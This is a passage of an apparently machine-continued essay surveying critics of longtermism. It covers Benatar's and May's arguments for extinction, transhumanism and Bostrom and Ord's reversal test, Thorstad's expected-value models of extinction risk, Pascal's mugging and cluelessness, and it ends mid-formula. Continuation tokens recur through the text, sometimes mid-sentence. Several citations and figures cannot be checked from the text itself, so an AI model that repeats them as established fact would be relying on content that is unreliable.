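Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and no worse as far as pleasure is concerned, because someone who never exists doesn't miss it. A delightful life with a single pinprick would therefore be worse than never existing. He also thinks real lives contain far more pain than that, and that people overrate their lives because they are optimistic and get used to hardship.

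Benatar uses this difference to explain the procreation asymmetry. He also observes that we don't feel sorry for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island, but we are glad that nobody is suffering there. He concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity die out, the sooner the better. He doesn't want anyone killed, since people who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to live.

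Benatar's critics ask why the absence of pain should be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is only "not bad". Benatar compares two people, one who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and one who never falls ill but would recover slowly. Quick recovery is good for the first, and the second is no worse off without it. But quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure is good for its own sake. Someone who wants to keep the procreation asymmetry could instead adopt Frick's explanation, which, unlike Benatar's, doesn't imply that a pinprick makes a wonderful life worse than never existing.

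In a 2018 essay for *The New York Times*, the American philosopher Todd May argued that human extinction would be a tragedy but might still make the world better, because of what people do to other animals. People raise tens of billions of animals a year in factory farms, destroy animals' habitats and change the climate. May doesn't think human life is bad for humans, and he accepts that people also bring art, science and a kind of reason that other animals lack. But he asks how much animal suffering we would be willing to accept to save Shakespeare. Like Benatar, he opposes killing people who are already alive, and his argument is about whether there should be more people.

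A person could accept everything May says about animals and still prefer reform to extinction. People could close factory farms without giving up Shakespeare's plays. Human extinction also wouldn't end animal suffering, since wild animals starve, fall ill and eat one another alive, and more of them would live on the land we left. If humans ever learn to reduce that suffering safely, their extinction would remove the only species likely to try. May's case is therefore strongest if people will never treat animals much better than they do now.

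## Critics of the technological future that Bostrom and Ord hope for

People who agree that humanity should survive may still disagree about what it should become. Bostrom and Ord can't avoid this disagreement, because whether a peaceful world of ordinary people counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's potential includes.

### The posthuman ideal

Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), transhumanists mainly hope for much longer lives and much greater intelligence and wellbeing. Bostrom has written that permanently preventing such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

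Bostrom and Ord think we are poor judges of what we would gain. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and we may be missing things just as good.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers what people would do all day if technology had solved their practical problems. Machines would do the paid work, but he thinks the problem goes beyond unemployment. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a robot might raise children better than their parents. Bostrom answers that people could still enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Other people would also give them purposes that a robot couldn't fulfil for them,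 such as cooking a birthday dinner for a grandmother who wants her grandchild to make it.

In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord describes how long humanity could last, how far it could spread and how good life could become. He takes the best moments of ordinary lives as a sign of how much better the rest could be. He says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because it is *Homo sapiens*, and that keeping people forever as they are now might squander our legacy. But he would leave that decision for the long reflection.

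Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population assume that minds can run on computers. In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

Suppose a machine scans your brain without damaging it and starts a copy. You are still sitting in the chair, so the copy seems to be somebody else. If the scan had destroyed your brain, the copy would have been the same, and it is hard to see how destroying your brain could make the copy you. Now suppose surgeons instead replace 1 per cent of your brain each month with circuits that do the same job. You feel no different after each operation, and it is hard to believe that any one of them ends your life. After a hundred months, your brain is entirely electronic. Chalmers takes both arguments seriously. He is reasonably confident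 that a person would survive gradual replacement, and less sure that a person would survive as a scanned copy.

On the total view, it matters whether an upload is conscious, but not whether it is the same person as the human it was copied from. A happy upload is as valuable as any other happy person, and a galaxy full of unconscious uploads is worth nothing. Someone alive today who hopes to escape death by uploading needs the upload to be conscious and also to be her.

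### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep the less reliable service and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

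To test for this bias, Bostrom and Ord imagine a safe, cheap treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. A critic thinks the results would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. They then ask her whether it would be good to make everyone slightly *less* intelligent. She will almost certainly say no. This commits her to the view that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Very few of the possible levels can be optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were at one. If she can't explain the coincidence, we have reason to suspect bias.

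Sometimes there is a good explanation for why the present level of a trait would be best. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. Making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. But Bostrom and Ord don't think evolution explains why our present intelligence would be best. In the past, bigger brains required scarce food and made childbirth more dangerous, and evolution favours reproduction, not happiness.

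They add a second test for critics who worry about the costs and risks of change. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and lowers everyone's intelligence by 5 IQ points. Nobody can remove the poison, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by 5 points, and most people would want to use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear by itself, so everyone will soon be 5 points cleverer than people are today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should add more poison to prevent this. If people let the poison disappear, they accept the same gain in intelligence that the critic rejected when the therapy alone would have produced it.

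The tests cover only consequences. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that someone who thinks redesigning children is wrong in itself can accept everything in them. They also say that the first test is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test therefore gives only limited support to the posthuman ideal, which is a very large change.

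Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the poison and the therapy many times until people are far more intelligent than they are now. They ask at what point anyone should refuse the therapy or keep the poison. There may be such a point even if a critic can't identify it. The test makes it unlikely that today's level of intelligence is the best, but the best level might be only slightly higher. Temkin and Rachels, who think a series of improvements can end in something worse than the start, could accept each early step and still reject the final result.

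### Gifts and very long lives

The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the desire for control. In "The Case against Perfection" (2004), he argues that parents should accept their children as gifts instead of designing them, which he describes as being "open to the unbidden". He also thinks successful people are more willing to share with others when they see their talents as luck. If parents could buy talent, their children might think they owed nobody anything. He does not object to medicine that heals.

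Bostrom and Ord say that Sandel's view may pass the reversal test, because he seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children than they do now. The poisoned water is not much of a problem for him either, because using the therapy against a poison is medicine, and nobody has designed anyone when the poison goes away. A better reply is that people can want enhancement without wanting control. A mother who would love any child she had can still support a public health programme that makes all children a little cleverer. Sandel's argument is much stronger against parents who try to design a child to be a chess champion.

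Temkin instead worries that very long lives could make the world worse even if they are good for everyone who has one, because people who rarely die leave little room for children. If everyone had the 1,400-year life expectancy from Bostrom's 2026 paper, a steady population of eight billion would have about 5.7 million births a year, compared with about 130 million now.

Bostrom could reply that there is plenty of room in space. Critics of longer lives must also answer the reversal test. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, worried that a very long life might be worth less and wondered whether people already live too long. It then said it would not want to shorten lives, and Bostrom and Ord complain that it did not pursue the subject further. Temkin's argument gives a reason to think that some lifespan is best for the world, but not that it is the one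 we have.

### An ideal that few people share

Cremer and Kemp released the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They object to defining catastrophe in terms of the posthuman ideal, though they don't try to show that the ideal itself is wrong. They call the outlook behind the definition the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable society without major new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

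The critics have only indirect evidence that few people share this outlook. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who replied were men, and the respondents' median age was between 30 and 33. Nobody knows how many people outside the association would accept transhumanism, but most probably wouldn't accept all three views.

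Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that because nobody knows which view is true, a small group shouldn't decide which risks everyone has to take. Ord answers that humanity's potential includes all the futures open to it, and that people can choose among them once humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that this is the wrong order, because people can't tell which futures to guard against until they have some idea of what they want to protect.

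Ord's answer is convincing for extinction, which would prevent people from achieving any ideal, including the ideals of people who hate transhumanism. Anyone who is unsure which future is best has a reason to keep the options open. His answer is less convincing for a permanent return to life without farming, which he also counts as a catastrophe. Foraging could not feed eight billion people, so most of them would die first, which would be terrible on any view. But whether the survivors' descendants would have lost humanity's potential depends on whether you care more about technology or something else, such as equality. Cremer and Kemp therefore suggest studying the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good.

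They also fear that the field's remedies could be dangerous. Governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and human extinction would be the biggest emergency. To deal with the threat of nuclear war, the United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters.

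Critics also complain that the field treats dangerous technologies as inevitable. Its researchers recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, instead of asking for bans. Cremer and Kemp's example of a successful ban is a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curbed research on the subject.

That complaint is fair to some writers, but it isn't an objection to the longtermist argument. If the far future counts as much as it did in Bostrom's 2003 paper, the best time to launch superintelligence could be more than a century away, which supports a very long ban if anyone could enforce it.

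### Whether a huge future could excuse present harm

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk and is now one of the field's fiercest critics, thinks the longtermist argument itself is dangerous. Torres's 2021 essay in Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change won't be an existential risk unless warming runs out of control. Torres argues that people who compare everything with trillions of future lives trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimise future ones.

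For example, on Bostrom's most cautious estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If a government could achieve that by starting a war that killed 50 million people, the benefit would outweigh the deaths by this calculation.

The best reply is that some acts are wrong even when their expected benefits outweigh their harms. Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about duty to acts that break no serious moral rule, and Ord warns readers of *The Precipice* never to feel licensed to do whatever it takes. A practical reason against a massacre is that nobody could know it would make humanity a millionth of a percentage point safer. But the total view contains no rule against killing, so a longtermist needs another basis for that rule. Greaves and MacAskill also think people lose the freedom to favour themselves when the stakes are high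 enough, so they need to explain why the rule against killing would still hold.

Constraints answer only part of the charge, because they forbid people to cause harm but don't require them to prevent it. A donor who switches from buying bednets to funding AI safety research kills nobody, although children may die of malaria as a result. She could reply that AI safety also protects people alive today, but on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, bednets would save about three times as many of them.

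Torres has since worked with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR. The two use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* explains, they wanted to know why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and they trace much of the motivation to Anglo-American eugenics.

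Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised its name in the 1950s and was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a view isn't false because of who held it first, and someone can want longer lives for everybody without wanting to control who has children. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label groups together people who disagree sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early transhumanist, now wants governments to halt advanced AI research, while others under the same label want to speed it up.

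Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. In the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that nobody can properly test the safety of a system whose purpose is undefined, the way engineers can test one built for a particular job. Many longtermists would agree, and this is one reason they fear such systems.

### Institutions and money

The American philosopher Alice Crary thinks longtermists can't see injustice properly. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that they add up wellbeing from an imaginary point of view outside society, but injustice depends on history and on how institutions work. A figure for a community's welfare, for instance, doesn't show whether its members are poor because someone took their land. She complains that when Ord and MacAskill discuss climate change, they consider clean energy, geoengineering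 and agreements to cut emissions, but not changes to the economic system.

Defenders of effective altruism reply that their method allows them to study social movements and use evidence that isn't numerical. Crary doesn't believe them, but it seems too strong to say that longtermists can't study social movements, since MacAskill does so in his historical account of the abolition of slavery. She has a better case about what they usually do, since Greaves and MacAskill's cost estimates cover asteroids, pandemics and AI but not political reform.

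Crary also cites a 2013 thesis by the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. He later added that he doesn't think their lives are worth more in themselves, and that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. But the problem remains that anyone who ranks actions only by their distant effects may have to rank people by how useful they are. A longtermist can avoid this by giving people an equal claim to be saved, which again means considering more than distant effects.

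Other criticisms concern longtermism's supporters and their money. Before it went bankrupt in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation. In the lecture *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermism lets technology companies present their work as philanthropy and play down the harm it does now. Elon Musk has called "Astronomical Waste" probably the most important paper ever written.

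Longtermism isn't false just because billionaires like it, but it relies on some guesses, such as how much safety a billion dollars would buy. It is reasonable to check those guesses more carefully when the people making them depend on donors who share their views. It is also odd to use longtermism as an excuse for building AI, because Ord thinks AI is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The excuse works only if you add that somebody will build it anyway, or that the rewards are worth the risk. Crary also doubts that language models will become agents. Ord once took comfort in the same thought but no longer does.

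### Which dangers are urgent

In May 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, at a time when the world was still dealing with COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They think the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. According to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they believe the best protection against extinction is a strong research community that works on better-understood risks from existing systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also puts more immediate harms first, especially when researchers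 have limited resources.

The strongest reply to these critics is that if AI could kill everyone within a few decades, most of the victims are already alive, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on future generations. How urgent a problem is also depends on how long it takes to solve. If a danger is ten years away and the defence takes fifteen years to build, work on it is already late. The two sides could still agree on many measures, such as letting outside inspectors test a system before its release. They disagree most when one budget has to cover both sides' priorities, because the right split then depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

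Kemp (2025) also thinks the danger comes from people with power. In *Goliath's Curse*, he argues that for most of our history people lived in fluid, fairly equal groups. Farming then produced stores of grain that a few people could seize, and hierarchies grew up around them. He studies 324 fallen regimes and empires and argues that corrupt elites captured them, causing extreme inequality that eventually led to collapse. According to Publishers Weekly's review, his evidence that farming quickly made life worse includes women's toe and knee bones deformed by hours of grinding grain. This view of farming helps explain why he doubts that losing agriculture would destroy humanity's potential.

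Many very unequal states lasted for centuries, so a list of states that fell can't by itself show that inequality brought them down. Kemp's explanation holds only if societies with less inequality lasted longer, or if collapses followed rises in inequality more often than expected by chance.

If Kemp is right, inequality is a risk factor in Ord's sense, and longtermists have a new reason to worry about it. Greaves and MacAskill already fear a dictator with a superintelligent army. Unlike them, Kemp would start with political reform, as a defence against every hazard at once. He thinks the next collapse is likely to be global, swift and irreversible unless people bring concentrated power under democratic control.

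## Whether the value of preventing extinction has been miscalculated

Most critics of longtermism reject something in its ethics, such as the value of creating happy people. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the total view and the use of expected value for the sake of argument, but thinks longtermists have miscalculated the value of preventing extinction.

### Why more danger doesn't mean more value

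Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that Ord had used. Each century humanity gets through is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of getting through two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

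At Ord's 1 in 6, the future is worth only five centuries of human life. At 1 in 1,000, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later risks. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does get through, it has this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

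*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Halving the higher risk is more likely to save humanity, but if humanity faces a 20 per cent risk every century, it can expect a shorter future. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only *v*, the value of one century of human life.

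If ten billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 1 in 6 per century, getting through this century is worth 60 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion, which would save 0.06 lives, more than twice as many as bednets would. The same sum spent on preventing pandemics would save about 0.00001 lives, less than a two-thousandth of what bednets would save. So the value of preventing extinction is no longer astronomical, but AI safety still saves more lives than bednets if the estimate of how much $100 lowers the risk is right.

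Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the large estimates. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the cube of that number, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5*v*. But with a risk of 0.2 per cent, cubic growth makes a 10 per cent cut worth about 75 million *v*, so growth raises the value of the cut far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth only five-ninths of *v*.

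Exponential growth is the exception. If the risk is 1 in 6 per century, the future has infinite value when every century is at least 20 per cent better than the one before, for ever. Thorstad finds such endless growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

A similar problem could affect how much societies choose to spend on preventing extinction. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to have descendants who benefit from long-term investments. This weakens their incentive to reduce the risk.

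### What changes if the danger passes

The result is very different if only this century is dangerous. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 now and 1 in 1,000 in every later century. Getting through this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and cutting its risk by *f* is worth

*f* × 1/6 × 1,000*v* ≈ 167*fv*.

A 10 per cent cut is now worth almost 17 centuries of human life instead of a tenth of a century. The cut is also worth more when the present risk is higher, as most people would expect. If the present risk were 1 in 60, the same 10 per cent cut would be worth a tenth as much.

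Someone who thinks the present risk is high therefore needs the time of perils hypothesis to get a huge payoff. She also needs the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20 per cent throughout the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
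|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend and will probably live a long, happy life if she survives it. She should spend heavily on surviving. If the danger lasts a year instead, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

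The main difficulty is explaining why the risk should fall. Pessimists think it is high because people have invented dangerous technologies, and they will presumably invent more. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad asks how that could reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Political unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's survival. But China and India each already have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Even for the United States, with about 4 per cent, it would multiply that number by only about 25.

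Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk could rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but notes that consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas technology causes most of the risk in Ord's table. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

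In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, halting technological development isn't safe. They argue that faster development can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people willing to pay more for safety. Their 2024 version adds that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption, but the argument that greater wealth leads people to spend more on safety still depends on somebody buying the right amount.

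Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence. Distance might protect people once they have spread across many light years, but that would take millennia.

Matthew Rendall questioned this reasoning in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), then wrote a broader reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He points out that some risks do not recur every century. If superintelligence is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, that danger may be over. A friendly superintelligence might also remove other risks. Rendall thinks there may be a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Thorstad set aside the argument about AI because it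 was too complicated for one paper, but this is a large omission, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk.

Even a small chance of lasting safety can change the result. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 1 in 6 for ever and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 1 in 1,000 after this century, cutting this century's risk is worth about 17.6*fv*. Chappell thinks it isn't enough for Thorstad to call the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

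Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that anyone can make up a high-stakes scenario and give it a 1 per cent chance. He imagines a "time of carols", when everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils is more plausible, but the versions that make preventing extinction most valuable combine several strong claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Chappell answered that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols, and that he had only been explaining how expected value works.

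Chappell is right about expected value, but the probability needs evidence, as Thorstad says, and a small probability of a moderate fall in risk isn't enough to give the cut astronomical value. A 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to 1 in 1,000 raises the value of the cut only from *fv* to about 2.7*fv*. If the risk would instead fall to 1 in a million, a 1 per cent chance raises it to almost 1,700*fv*. People have lived with low natural risks for 2,000 centuries, so a long safe period isn't absurd, but nobody has experienced one with advanced technology.

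### Three more corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad looks at particular estimates. The journal *Ethics* published it in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

The first mistake concerns Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. The claim assumes a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. For even a millionth of a percentage point's chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk below about 2 in a million per century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. This seemingly tiny cut could therefore require almost perfect safety from millions of generations that nobody alive today can control. Bostrom can reply that if the time of perils is real, surviving this century gives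 humanity a good chance of reaching that future.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures, including the $250 billion programme, come from a paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that humanity would last a million years if no pandemic killed it. But people saved from a pandemic might die out in a war a century later. Thorstad's corrections change the lowest cost per year of life saved under each of their three methods:

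| Method | No other risks | Total risk of 20 per cent a century | Same, but the spending helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| Second | $31 | $12,500 | about $60,000 |
| Third | $18 | $7,100 | about $35,000 |

Bednets cost about $100 per year of life saved. The first method gives the lowest costs because it uses the highest estimate of biological risk, up to 2 per cent a century. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, the last figure in the first row would be about $150. Whether biosecurity can compete with bednets therefore depends heavily on how dangerous pandemics are.

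The third mistake is to ask how many people a place could support instead of how many are likely to live there. MacAskill imagines ten billion people a century for 500 million years, but birth rates in many countries are too low to keep the population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settled at 1.66 births per woman, only about 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Thorstad cites their work as forthcoming in the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues.

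The projection is close to the 25 billion lives at which, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety does as much good as bednets. But it also implies extinction, since a population that never replaces itself eventually dies out. Groups with large families might reverse the decline, though Thorstad notes that their birth rates are falling too. Nobody can know how many children people will want in the year 3000, and even a 1 per cent chance of 10^14 future lives adds a trillion to the expected total. The projection also leaves out digital minds, which people could program to multiply.

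In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025), Mathers asked other effective altruists how they would answer Thorstad's criticisms. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the usual numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025). In a passage that Thorstad quotes, he gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future people a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. That still leaves an expected 10^48 people, so lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would save an expected 10^28 lives. He adds that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a still larger population would raise the total further. Very unlikely scenarios can therefore account for most of the expected value.

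### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom put numbers on this problem in "Pascal's Mugging". Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will really use magic to reward him for his wallet is 1 in 10^16. The mugger offers him 10^18 happy days, so the expected reward is

10^18 ÷ 10^16 = 100 happy days,

which is more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal had given a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

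Pascal might say that the bigger the promise, the less likely it is to be true. This reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows. He could refuse all such offers by setting a limit on how good an outcome can be, but the total view has no such limit, because every extra happy life adds as much value as the one before.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas explain why it is hard to justify refusing a gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose you can either save 100 lives for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Most people would take the gamble. You could then swap it for a gamble that is 99 per cent as likely to succeed but saves ten times as many lives, and so on. After 2,000 swaps, the prize is enormous but the chance of winning it is only about 1 in 540 million. If each swap is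 an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, the final gamble is better than saving 100 lives for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, according to it, the final gamble is worth taking. On a timid theory, at least one of the swaps is not worth making, so at some point no reward, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of success. Timid theories also make remote events matter. If extra lives count for less once the universe has enough happy people, a donor may have to find out how many aliens live in distant galaxies before choosing a charity. Parfit's Egyptology objection to the average view applies here too.

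In his defence of fanaticism, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises another problem for rejecting it. Someone who rejects it may prefer the safe option now only because she is ignorant of remote events, even though she knows that she would prefer the gamble whatever she learned about them.

Jeffrey Russell, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, doubts that these arguments favour fanaticism, because the general principles behind them conflict with it. Imagine a game in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. You save 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + …, which is infinite. A fanatic would therefore choose this game over saving any finite number of lives for certain. But every possible result is finite, so whatever the result, she would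 want to swap it for another game, which means that she too knows in advance that learning the result will change her mind.

So both positions have problems. People who follow expected value can at least avoid acting on the first frightening story they hear. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends looking for credible bounds on the probability and stakes of such a claim, and for rival claims that are just as important in expectation. Pascal, for instance, should consider whether giving away his wallet might be equally likely to deprive him of 10^18 happy days.

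### Whether the case needs tiny probabilities

One person can usually make only a tiny difference to the risk of catastrophe, even when that risk is as large as 1 in 6. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by only 1 in 100,000.

Some people avoid fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, suggested a threshold of around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and, recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10^16. The billion-dollar programme meets Borel's threshold, but a $100 donation to it does not. Greaves and MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks a driver is fanatical for wearing a seat belt.

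It seems better to apply the threshold to what donors can do together than to each donation separately. If ten million people each ignored the effect of their own $100, they would never fund a billion-dollar programme that all of them thought worthwhile. Considering payments together doesn't help the mugger's case, because he is either honest or lying, and ten million victims who all paid him would be no more likely to get their reward than one.

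Thorstad replies that longtermists often need several unlikely things to be true at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the time of perils is real, the chance that spending $1 billion leads to an astronomically long future is 1 in 10 million, which fails Borel's test. Doubts about population ethics and fanaticism lower it further. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes" because each doubt can take a few zeros off the value of preventing extinction, even if no single doubt refutes longtermism.

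His argument matters most to strong longtermists, whose view depends on the far future outweighing everything else. A government that only wants to protect people alive today and the next few generations doesn't need to assume that we live in a time of perils, although it still needs evidence that its spending will reduce the risk.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

All of these estimates assume that people can tell whether their actions make the far future better or worse. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose descendants, more than two thousand years later, is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and we cannot foresee most of the effects of our own actions either.

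One answer is that hidden effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose an act will save one life now, and its later effects are equally likely to save or cost a million lives. The later effects matter a million times more, but their expected value is

(0.5 × 1,000,000) − (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 0,

so the expected value of the act is still one life. The bandit had no reason to think that sparing the woman was more likely to lead to a tyrant than to a great doctor.

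Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She uses "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real reasons on both sides. A charity that saves children from malaria may change how fast a population grows, and there are arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them. These effects are not random, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly. In the example above, if the chance of losing a million lives were 50.0001 per cent instead of 50, the act would lose one life in expectation. Nobody can estimate a charity's effects over centuries that precisely.

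Many longtermists think that preventing extinction avoids this problem, since it is easier to know that people will exist than how they will live. Thorstad disagrees. He argues that if researchers overlooked three important factors in their calculations, they have probably overlooked others. Chappell thinks such doubts go too far. He argues that the inventor of the paperclip probably left the world with more paperclip-shaped objects, even though nobody can trace all the invention's effects.

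Chappell's example makes it reasonable to expect that preventing a deadly pandemic will lead to more people existing. It is less useful for judging whether their lives will be good, or whether a project could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. For example, research that makes an AI system more reliable could also lead its developers to release it sooner.

### How quickly influence fades

Even if people know whether their actions make the future better or worse, later events could wipe out the effect. The philosopher Christian Tarsney studied this problem in "The epistemic challenge to longtermism" (2023). His model compares spending $1 million to provide 10,000 years of healthy life now with spending it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 10^14.

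The second option matters only until some later event makes it irrelevant. If humanity dies out anyway in the year 8000, for instance, surviving until then makes no difference after that date. If such an event has a constant yearly probability *r*, the chance that the effect lasts for *t* years is about *e*^(−*rt*). The expected gain is then

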